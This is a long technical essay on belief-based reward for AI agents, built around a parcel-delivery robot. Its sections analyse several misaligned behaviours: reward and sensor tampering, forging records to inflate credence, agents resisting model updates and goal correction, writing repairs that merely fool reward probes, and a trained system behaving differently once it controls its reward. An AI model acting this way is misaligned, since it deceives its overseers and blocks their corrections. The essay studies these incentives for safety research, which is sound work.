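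What the robot does about this beforehand depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues first consider an agent that takes future changes to its predictive model into account. Today's robot foresees that tomorrow's robot will stay in the depot, which by today's model is worth 0. Their Claim 8 is that such an agent may therefore want to preserve its predictive model. Suppose the new model would raise the delivery rate from 0.8 to 0.9 if it kept the old order, and would reduce it to 0 if it reversed it. The robot will resist the update if it thinks the chance of a reversal is above 1/9, since

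```
0.9 × (1 − 1/9) = 0.8
```

It might instead accept the new model if the designer changed the reward function to match.

The other design plans as if its present model will choose all of its future actions, so no path from today's decision to today's reward passes through tomorrow's model. According to Claim 9, this agent has no incentive to influence its predictive model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private. The agent also won't protect itself from the reversal. If training reverses the numbers, the next day's robot will stay in the depot until somebody corrects the reward function.

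The same choice arises when the reward function itself can change. In another version of the grid, the reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. It switches to rewarding diamonds if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change the rewards itself by standing on certain squares. Everitt and colleagues work out the best plan for each of three agents.

| Agent | Best plan |
|---|---|
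| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Uses its present reward function and foresees changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores changes | Doesn't avoid the user, so ends up collecting diamonds |

The designer wants diamonds, so an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function is better here. An agent that foresees them would be better if the main danger were an accident that damaged a correct reward function. The choice of learning algorithm may unintentionally determine which kind of agent the designer gets. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, take such changes into account, while another algorithm, Q-learning, may naturally ignore them.

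### Reading the belief correctly

Under Claim 9, the robot has no incentive to change the predictive model, but the reward function still has to interpret the belief state correctly. If it rewards some odd belief state that doesn't represent success, the robot can earn reward by getting into that state through ordinary actions. Everitt and colleagues argue that belief states are readable in principle, because an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs. That doesn't help much with a large neural network if nobody knows which parts represent parcels.

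The belief state must also contain information about whether the parcel arrived. If the arrival affects nothing the robot could ever see, training a model to predict observations does not reward keeping track of it. A reward for confirmed deliveries can encourage the robot to go and look, but only if looking would show whether the parcel arrived.

The condition that the model is private requires the model and its belief states to affect the outside world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the depot's staff read the robot's credence directly and unlock a customer's gate whenever it exceeds 0.9. The robot then has a reason to raise its credence even if it cares only about the real parcel. The condition is awkward for designers, who may well want to monitor an agent's beliefs and act on what they find.

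An agent may have a world model even if nobody gave it one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent good enough at reaching a wide range of goals must have learned an approximate model of how its environment responds to actions. The paper gives an algorithm for recovering that model from the agent's choices. Agents that can reach longer goals must have more accurate models. However, the recovered model describes only which states follow which actions. A reward function based on the agent's beliefs also needs the agent's current credence that the parcel arrived.

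In practice, researchers read beliefs from neural networks with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a modern trial of belief-based reward, although their aim was to reduce false claims in a language model's answers. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT through web search, and trained probes to predict the verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes estimated whether the repair had worked, and their output became the main part of the reward.

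During training, these reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's repairs. This prevented the problem that (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) illustrate, because training couldn't change how the frozen copy encoded the probed beliefs.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted and 13 from the repairs themselves. The other 35 came from inserting repairs while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Without inserted repairs, the trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement didn't come simply from saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini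 check everything.

The frozen copy closes one route to false reward, but the new model writes the text that the copy reads, so it could still learn to write repairs that merely convince the copy. Prasad and colleagues found that learning to make good repairs was easier than evading the probes, but they say this might change with more training. They also used much the same Gemini procedure to label the training data and to measure the results. They checked many verdicts by hand, but a consistent mistake by Gemini could still have affected both.

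### Learning the goal without steering the evidence

To write a model-based utility function, a designer must be able to say exactly what the robot should value. In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the agent learns this by treating each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. It tries to maximise that function instead of the reward.

The agent can still cheat by manufacturing evidence for an easier goal. In one chess example, rewards are −1, 0 or 1. The agent has credence 2/3 that its designer wants it to win and 1/3 that its designer wants it to lose. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 either way, or a lost position, worth −1 if the designer wants a win and 1 if the designer wants a loss. Losing without manufacturing evidence has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the neutral position is better.

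Now suppose the agent can lose and also fix its reward sensor at 1. A lost position can truly earn 1 only if the designer wanted a loss. When the agent sees the 1, it will become certain that the designer wanted it to lose and will value its loss at 1, so it prefers to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without some restriction, an agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

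Their restriction compares two forecasts. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will read r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true value of s, according to the agent's credences about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

```
B(r | s) = C(r | s)   for every reward r and every state s the action might produce
```

In the lost position, C gives probability 2/3 to −1 and 1/3 to 1. If the agent fixes the sensor at 1, B gives probability 1 to a reading of 1. These forecasts disagree, so the agent is not allowed to fix the sensor. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, which would be very hard with a capable agent.

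The restriction works by preserving the agent's expected beliefs about its goal. For any utility function u, the agent's expected later credence is

```
sum over r of B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)
    = sum over r of C(u) × C(r | s, u)      (because B = C)
    = C(u)
```

This is conservation of expected evidence applied to beliefs about goals. The theorem didn't apply to the robot that edited its opinion of a useless tracking service, because the robot predicted the report with one set of probabilities and interpreted it with another. Everitt and Hutter's rule excludes that mismatch. The agent can still learn, since only the average of its possible later beliefs is fixed. In their example, deciding to look inside a fridge shouldn't change your credence that there is milk, but seeing milk should.

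Their main theorem says that the value of any permitted action is

```
V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)
```

The sensor reading has dropped out, so the agent has no incentive to corrupt it. The theorem requires that B and C agree whenever the sensor is honest and that the agent have at least one permitted action. To learn the right utility function, the agent also needs a sensor that stays honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.

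Some delusions can still pass the test. If the chess agent thought it equally likely that its designer wanted a win or a loss, a sensor that swapped −1 and 1 would leave both forecasts for the lost position at 1/2. The agent would gain nothing by installing the sensor, but the rule would allow it, and an agent that did so would learn the wrong goal.

Everitt and Hutter tried the rule in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four kinds of sensor. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always read −3 and one always read 3. The agent could move to any state and considered ten possible utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor read 3. The agent following the rule worked out its credences about the utility functions from two states whose sensors the experimenters knew to be accurate.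 Under most settings, the rule then allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

This confirms that the calculation works when the agent has exact probabilities. It doesn't show how an agent with learned, approximate forecasts would behave, since its B and C would almost never match exactly. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much mismatch the method can tolerate. Their theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward.

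Another difficulty is that one of the agent's candidate utility functions might value the reward sensor's reading itself. No reward can count as evidence against this function, because it matches every reading, accurate or not. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the function might start with a low enough credence that it never matters. But suppose the agent starts with 1% credence in this function, 9% in the true one and 90% in the others combined. If accurate rewards rule out all the others, its credence in the sensor function rises to 10%.

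*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a similar worry about trained AI systems. A system that never had the chance to tamper during training may later come to see its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism, and behave very differently once it can control that mechanism. Its training record would fit both this interpretation and its earlier one, so a designer couldn't tell from good behavior in training which one it would act on.

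### Rewriting the goal

An agent could also change its utility function instead of its beliefs or sensors. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that plays by typing its moves and discovers that a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. Whether it uses the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and whether it foresees that its later self will act differently.

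Suppose the parcel robot has the same opportunity. It earns an average of 0.8 a day and multiplies the value of each further day by 0.9, so its future is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8 if it leaves its utility unchanged. If it sets its utility to 1, its later self will have no reason to deliver anything.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees changed behavior | Keep goal | Change goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
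| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either way | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | No | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Yes | 8 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot changes its goal, and the realistic robot refuses to. The ignorant robot is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. The 2016 paper proves that a realistic agent will only make modifications that leave it doing equally well by its original utility function. Self-modification is therefore harmless if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its present goal. JGWeissman reaches the same conclusion for a single choice in the argument about present and later calculations.

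The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the inputs to the utility function. A realistic robot whose present utility depends on a sensor would refuse to rewrite its utility function but could still forge the sensor reading. It would also resist a designer who wanted to correct a badly chosen goal. If it learned by updating its utility function, it might remove its ability to learn.

The proof also assumes that the agent always chooses the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens when its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. If γ is the factor by which it discounts each further step, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

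```
ε / γ^(t − 1),   up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)
```

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit grows about tenfold every 22 steps and after 66 steps reaches the maximum of 10, which is everything the agent could have earned. The limit grows because the agent discounts future rewards. A loss of 1 that begins 44 steps from now counts as only about 0.01 today, so an agent that overlooks differences of 0.01 may accept a modification that leads to that loss.

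Mistaken beliefs are less dangerous in this respect. If the agent chooses perfectly but its forecasts are off by up to 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65 out of 10, and this limit doesn't grow with time. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this quickly. Still, their result means near-perfect planning isn't enough for the 2016 guarantee to hold over a long period.

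### When the model is wrong

Every remedy based on a model is vulnerable to the model's mistakes. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes a way to repair such mistakes, describes how an agent exploits them while practising inside its learned model. The agent finds places where the model's predictions are wrong and achieves high scores there that it can't repeat in the real environment. This differs from wireheading because the agent hasn't tampered with anything. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that a rotten footbridge will hold, the robot may choose it and lose the parcel.

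*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) investigates whether designers can avoid this. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that does better in reality. For example, a model is exploitable if it predicts that the road succeeds 80% of the time and the footbridge 90%, when the real rates are 80% and 70%. The paper proves that if an agent can choose from all policies, including ones that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equal. A model can still be exploitable when the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies.

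This may be less serious in practice than it sounds, because a reversal between two bad plans does no harm if the agent would never choose either. Under a relaxed definition that allows some tolerance, the paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the agent may plan without risking exploitation.

Mistakes about the agent's own sensors are the most troublesome for belief-based reward. A robot that wrongly trusts the footbridge will probably discover its mistake when the parcel falls in the river. But if its model doesn't account for the fact that a smear on the lens can look like a parcel, the robot may become confident of success, receive its reward and see nothing to correct the mistake. If such smears are easy to produce, training can teach the robot to produce them, even though the robot never tampers with its predictive model and Claim 9 still holds.

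*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) warns that when a world model supplies an agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to exploit the model's blind spots. It recommends continually correcting the model with evidence from the real environment. For the parcel robot, someone could visit a sample of doorsteps and retrain the model on what they find. But each retraining may change how the model encodes its beliefs, so the designer would also have to check that the reward function still reads them correctly.

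## Can an agent trust its own reading of its beliefs?

A designer can visit a sample of doorsteps to check whether the parcel robot's beliefs are correct, but the visits don't show what those beliefs are. A robot with an epistemic-state objective needs that information at two points. In the morning, to choose a plan, it has to predict the credence it will have that evening that the parcel arrived, which is the c in P(c | a). In the evening, the reward program needs the robot's actual credence. A robot that values parcels on doorsteps needs neither figure. It can use its credences to forecast where the parcel will be without having any opinion about what they are, just as people catch balls without knowing how sure they are of where the ball will land.

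### Three ways to inflate a reading

Suppose the robot's credence that the parcel arrived is 0.4. Its reward can come out higher than 0.4 for three different reasons.

| What happens | Credence afterwards | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Self-inspection misreads the credence | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The robot changes its credence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The robot changes the reader | 0.4 | 0.99 |

The robot can misread its own credence without any interference, for example when retraining reverses the order in which its model stores its two probabilities. If the robot changes its credence by forging its records and deleting the traces, self-inspection still gives the correct credence. But if it changes the mechanism that reads its credence, self-inspection returns 0.99 while the robot still thinks the parcel probably didn't arrive.

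More accurate self-inspection prevents only misreadings of the agent's beliefs. Even a perfect self-inspection mechanism would correctly report a forged credence of 0.99, and a robot that could rewrite the mechanism could do so however accurate it was.

In principle, a robot that values its credence has no reason to change the reader, because doing so would leave its credence at 0.4. But a reward program can respond to a credence only through some reading of it. Self-inspection is therefore an internal sensor, and an objective the designer wrote as U(c) can end up depending on an observation of c.

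Misreadings also do more harm when the robot has many plans to choose from. Suppose the reader overrates one plan in 50 so badly that it looks better than every plan the reader gets right. The chance that the reader overrates at least one plan is 10% with five plans and 87% with 100, and the robot will pick an overrated plan whenever there is one. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) describes the general tendency, known as Goodhart's curse, for a measure to diverge from the value it measures when an agent optimises the measure.

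### Credences about credences

Suppose the robot knows its reader is imperfect. Self-inspection returns a credence of 0.8. The robot thinks there is a 90% chance this is right and a 10% chance its credence is really 0.2, so its best estimate of its own credence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A cautious designer might reward only credences that the robot is sure it has read correctly. The reward then depends on how sure the robot is, which is another credence that it has to read. If each reading has an independent 90% chance of being right, three levels of readings are all right 73% of the time, and 22 levels less than 10% of the time. Adding levels never produces a reading that the robot can accept without checking.

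This doesn't stop an agent from acting, since it can act on a credence of 0.8 without checking it. The regress starts only if the agent has to check each reading before using it. Worley traces the problem to the sceptics of ancient Greece, who noticed that we can't know anything reliably without first knowing something reliably. He thinks the problem probably has no complete solution. In practice, he suggests taking a few assumptions for granted, preferably those that would do the least damage if they were false.

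Assuming that self-inspection is always right ends the regress, but the robot can then no longer represent a broken reader. Suppose the robot's credence is 0.4, it values the credence itself, and it could set the reader to 0.99. If it understands how the reader works, it predicts that its credence will stay at 0.4, so it leaves the reader alone. If it takes the reader to be infallible, it predicts that its credence will rise to 0.99 with the reading, so it tampers with the reader to make itself more confident. By Worley's standard this is a bad assumption to choose, because it gives the robot a reason to make the assumption false.

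The assumption may also require more certainty than even a perfect reader would justify. Christensen (2007) suggests in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* that an ideally rational agent could be perfect and still doubt that it is. A thousand correct readings in a row would be good evidence that the reader works, but they would be weaker evidence about the next reading if the robot had just gained access to the reader's code.

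### A credence that defeats itself

Even a perfectly accurate reading of a robot's credence causes trouble if success depends on that credence. Suppose a supervisor monitors the robot's credence that today's delivery will succeed, and sends help exactly when it is below 0.5. The delivery always succeeds with help and always fails without it, and the robot knows all this.

Any credence below 0.5 guarantees that help will come and the robot will succeed, and any other credence guarantees failure. If the robot finds that its credence is 0.3, it can infer that help will come, so its credence should be 1. But at 1 no help will come, so its credence should be 0, and at 0 help will come again. The robot therefore can't have a credence that it both knows and finds accurate.

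For the newspaper's AI, a prediction q was honest if f(q) = q, and the bank example had three such predictions. Here f(q) is 1 when q is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At 0.5, f jumps from above the line y = q to below it without meeting it, so no honest prediction exists.

The philosopher Michael Caie discussed a sentence of this kind in his 2013 paper "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence", one that is true exactly when a certain person's credence in it is below 0.5. He asked which credences in the sentence and its negation would be most accurate. Here is the same calculation for the delivery, using the Brier penalty for each credence.

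| Credence in success | Credence in failure | Result | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Failure | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Success | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Failure | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Failure | 0.25 |

The last row has the lowest possible penalty, but its credences add up to 1.5, which breaks the laws of probability. Caie concluded that aiming for accurate credences can require an agent to be incoherent.

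This conclusion depends on counting a credence's effect on the delivery, as Greaves did for Emily and the children in the summerhouse. Someone who ignores such effects, as Carr recommends, can reject the conclusion. But a robot that follows the laws of probability, knows the supervisor's rule and always knows its exact credence will still contradict itself under any scoring method.

### Giving up exact self-knowledge

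One way out is to let the robot know its credence only approximately. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked this out in 2013 in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". They were working on an older problem. In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". Christiano and colleagues replaced truth with probability and required that

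```
if  a < P(G) < b,  then  P(a < P(G) < b) = 1
```

for any fractions a and b. Let G stand for the success of the supervised delivery. If P(G) were 0.3, the robot would be certain that its credence was between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain of getting help, so P(G) would have to be 1. Credences above 0.5 lead to a similar contradiction. At exactly 0.5, however, the robot is certain that its credence is between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.499 and 0.501, but no such range reveals whether it is below 0.5. The robot can have credence 0.5 that it is, and no contradiction follows.

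*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the result a loophole in Tarski's theorem. The result guarantees that an agent can have consistent probabilities about its own probabilities, but not that they are accurate. The robot is half convinced that its credence is below 0.5 when it is exactly 0.5, and the delivery fails. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to calculate them.

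*How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, a 2015 paper by the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore, develops a different account, in which a sentence may have no exact probability, only a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. This avoids forcing an answer, but a reward program with U(c) = c would have no number to use.

### Learning what one believes

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) found a method that a computer can carry out, at least in principle, for handling uncertainty about logical facts, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give this a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that, because the rules of arithmetic determine the digit, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

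The robot's credence is also the output of a calculation. A robot that knew its own program and all its inputs could in principle work out its credence by reasoning alone, but it might not have time. Its uncertainty about its own beliefs would then be partly logical.

A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. Imaginary traders buy and sell these shares while a slow theorem prover settles more and more claims. The prices must prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast program could spot, some trader would make money from it indefinitely, so the prices have to adapt.

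The same pressure works on claims about the prices themselves. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be a list of claims that a fast program can write down, and let Pₙ be the prices on day n. The self-knowledge theorem says

```
if      a + δ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δ
then    Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − ε
```

where the margin δ and the error ε both shrink towards 0 as n grows. If the robot's credence in each day's delivery were 0.7, it would learn to be nearly certain that this credence was between 0.65 and 0.75. The theorem also covers the opposite case, in which the credence lies clearly outside the range and the inductor learns that it does.

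*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, gives an example of a self-defeating claim. A friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, your probability is above 80% and the claim is false, but if you become confident that you won't, your probability is below 80% and the claim is true. Your probability therefore settles so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below. A logical inductor does the same, and its probabilities for a series of such claims converge to 80%.

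A less precise scanner makes it easier to see why such an answer is reasonable. Suppose its reading can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If your probability q is near 0.8, the chance of a reading below 0.8 is

```
(0.85 − q) / 0.1
```

This equals q when q is about 0.773, so you can know that probability exactly and be right about it. With errors of up to 0.005, the two are equal at 0.797, and this value approaches 0.8 as the scanner improves. Similarly, a supervisor whose readings of the robot were slightly noisy would send help half the time when the robot's credence was 0.5, so the robot could know its credence and be accurate. The contradiction arises only if the threshold is perfectly sharp, which is easy to achieve in a program that reads a stored number.

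With a sharp threshold, the robot can still be well calibrated on average. If its credence were exactly 0.5 in each of 100 supervised deliveries, it would complete none of them. If its credence moved between 0.499 and 0.501, with half the days on each side of 0.5, it would complete 50 and be almost perfectly calibrated overall, even though it would be wrong every time within each group.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, which may be very long, so they don't show whether the robot has read tonight's credence correctly. The algorithm also doesn't choose actions or what to think about. The theorem assumes that the prices come from the algorithm as written, so a robot that could edit its prices would lose the guarantee.

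### When a later credence is worth believing

A robot that plans for a high credence this evening also has to consider what that credence will be worth as evidence. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called Reflection:

```
P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r
```

If you learned today that tomorrow you will have credence 0.9 that it will rain on Friday, and learned nothing else, you should have credence 0.9 now.

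Reflection implies conservation of expected evidence, because averaging over the possible values of r gives the present credence. But conservation doesn't imply reflection. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent with credence 0.5 in some claim that expects to work out whether the claim is true and then react insanely, so that its credence will be 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later credence is still 0.5, so its beliefs satisfy conservation. But if it learns that its later credence will be 1, it should conclude that the claim is false.

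Expected tampering breaks both principles. Suppose the robot gives today's delivery a 0.5 chance of success, and also thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it will tamper with its beliefs before the evening, whether or not the parcel arrives. Tampering always gives it a credence of 0.99. Honest inquiry gives it 0.99 or 0.01 equally often, and those credences are well calibrated. Then

```
P(later credence is 0.99)              = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
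P(later credence is 0.99 and success)  = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.4975
P(success | later credence is 0.99)    = 0.4975 / 0.75 = 0.66
```

So this morning, the robot should treat an evening credence of 0.99 as support for a credence of only about 0.66. It can trust an evening credence of 0.01, because tampering never produces one. Its expected evening credence is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.745, well above its present credence of 0.5.

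The right discount depends on how likely tampering is.

| Chance of tampering | What a later credence of 0.99 is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |

A small risk of tampering only slightly weakens the robot's confidence as evidence about the parcel. But a robot that values its later credence gets 0.99 from tampering and an average of 0.5 from honest inquiry, so it will tamper whenever it can. Anyone who knows this should put the chance of tampering near 1, and can then learn almost nothing about the parcel from the robot's confidence.

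After tampering, the robot won't apply this discount, because anything that leaves it 0.99 confident must also have erased its memory of the risk. People face a milder version of this problem when they go out drinking. Someone who expects to feel sure at midnight that they can drive home safely has good reason to leave the car keys behind, though they may well forget that reason by then.

Reflection can also fail for a robot that never tampers. With the supervisor and the 0.5 threshold, learning that the later credence will be 0.6 should convince the robot that the delivery will fail. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by again giving up some precision. Their self-trust theorem uses a weight W that is 0 when the later credence is at most p and rises steadily to 1 over a narrow range above p:

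```
E_now(truth × W) ≥ p × E_now(W)      (approximately, in the long run)
```

Here truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Roughly, a logical inductor expects that when its later self gives a claim more than 70% credence, the claim will be true at least 70% of the time, provided the inductor can't determine that credence too precisely. The later self must be the same algorithm after more time to think, and a tampering robot violates this condition.

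### Trusting a successor

A robot that rewrites its own program, or builds another robot to take over its round, has to trust reasoning it hasn't yet seen. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, treats these cases together. An agent that is part of the world has no special access to its future self, which they describe as just another part of its environment. The new version should also be more capable than the old one, or there would be little point in building it.

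In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the problem for agents that act only on proof. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, which creates a repeating pattern.

Suppose the robot takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The robot can't check every decision that its successor will ever make. It would like to argue that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the successor proves is true, and therefore that its actions will be safe. The argument needs the robot to prove

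```
□φ → φ
```

for every statement φ about safety, where □φ means that a proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a consistent system can prove this only for statements that it can already prove. A system that proved it for every statement could prove anything at all, including that every action is safe.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring statement ψ, much like the self-defeating claims above. Suppose a system proves □φ → φ for some φ. Then it can also prove the following:

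```
1.  ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)        by construction
2.  □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ)     from 1
3.  □ψ → □φ             from 2, since □ψ → □□ψ
4.  □ψ → φ              from 3 and □φ → φ
5.  ψ                   from 1 and 4
6.  □ψ                  because 5 is a proof of ψ
7.  φ                   from 4 and 6
```

The difficulty extends beyond mathematical proof. If □φ means "the agent believes φ", the argument still works as long as the agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic can prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief make these assumptions and become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. One of them, for example, assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction. This assumption is equivalent to □φ → φ where φ is a contradiction, so by Löb's theorem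 the logic proves the contradiction. The paper presents two weaker logics that avoid this.

A proof-based robot can justify activating a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can justify only a still weaker one, so deductive power may keep shrinking along the chain. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) summarises two of their constructions, in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. It also describes an easier case, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

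*Working through a small tiling result* takes another approach by proving that a proof of safety will exist when the program needs one, instead of proving safety directly. The program then never has to assert that whatever its successor proves is true. People outside the system still have to believe that its proofs are sound, and according to the post, the approach is likely to be brittle.

Hibbard doubted that proof was the right standard. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that a proof about the physical world still depends on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that the agent's memory is reliable, and that such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The parcel robot, for example, could start from a forged delivery record and construct a valid proof that the parcel had arrived.

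### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results of that kind. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

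Their agents use updateless decision theory, which picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, trust is easy to prove because a later self has nothing left to decide. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying and want results that meet what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a later self without predicting exactly what it will do.

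They therefore turn to an agent that makes each choice separately. Suppose the robot will choose a road at noon, after several hours of calculation. In the morning it could rewire itself to take the north road. Their argument against rewiring goes roughly like this:

```
value of rewiring the noon choice to the north road
  = value of carrying on, given that the noon robot takes the north road
  ≤ value of carrying on, given that the noon robot takes the best road
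  ≤ value of carrying on, given that the noon robot takes the road its rule selects
  = value of carrying on
```

The robot doesn't need to know which road it will take, but the fourth line requires it to trust its own choice a great deal. It must expect at least as much from "whichever road I select" as it would if it already knew the best road. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

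The proof also has to exclude cases where an agent fails to coordinate its own choices. In one example, an agent presses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, its expected payoff is $10q for green and $5(1 − q) for red, so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. An agent that pressed red twice for this reason would have been better off rewiring itself to press green.

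*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the demand for faith. If the robot can misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε, it may prefer rewiring, but by no more than ε. The paper describes conditions under which a learning agent's average preference for rewiring shrinks to zero over time. A low average can include rare but serious exceptions. If the preference were 1 on rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1,000,000, and zero otherwise, the average after a million rounds would be only 0.000007, but the agent might have rewired itself permanently on the first round. Demski and colleagues raise the related problem that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences.

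Their 2025 theorems treat self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as intended. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski describes a second paper, "Communication & Trust", in which any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement. It seems closer to the situation of a real robot, which could damage its memory by driving through a puddle. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, he is now modelling human and AI progress as two logical inductors to study when one should trust the other.

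*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact self-verification. It argues that self-improving systems lack an accurate model of how they process inputs, make mistakes and respond to their own modifications. A robot with such a model could predict how editing its beliefs would affect its deliveries. If it valued its credence, it could use the same predictions to choose the most effective edit.

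The theorems about trust don't rule this out, because they assume that the world is "fair", meaning that utility depends on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. The objective U(c) = c breaks that assumption. If two robots delivered identical parcels by the same route, and one edited its credence to 0.99 on the way, that robot would score higher.

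## How well do current AI models judge their own success?

The parcel robot has one credence that the parcel arrived, and the problem was reading it correctly. It isn't obvious where to find such a number in a language model. Suppose a model has just tried to fix a bug in a program. A researcher who wants to know how confident it is in the fix could examine the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, ask it for a percentage, measure its internal activity, or rely on its closing message that the bug is fixed. These methods may well give different answers.

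### Four candidates for a model's credence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. These probabilities are a natural measure of confidence for a one-word answer, but they work badly for longer answers because the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each has a total probability of 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.36. The total may be low only because there are many ways to word the same answer, and the probability is split among them.

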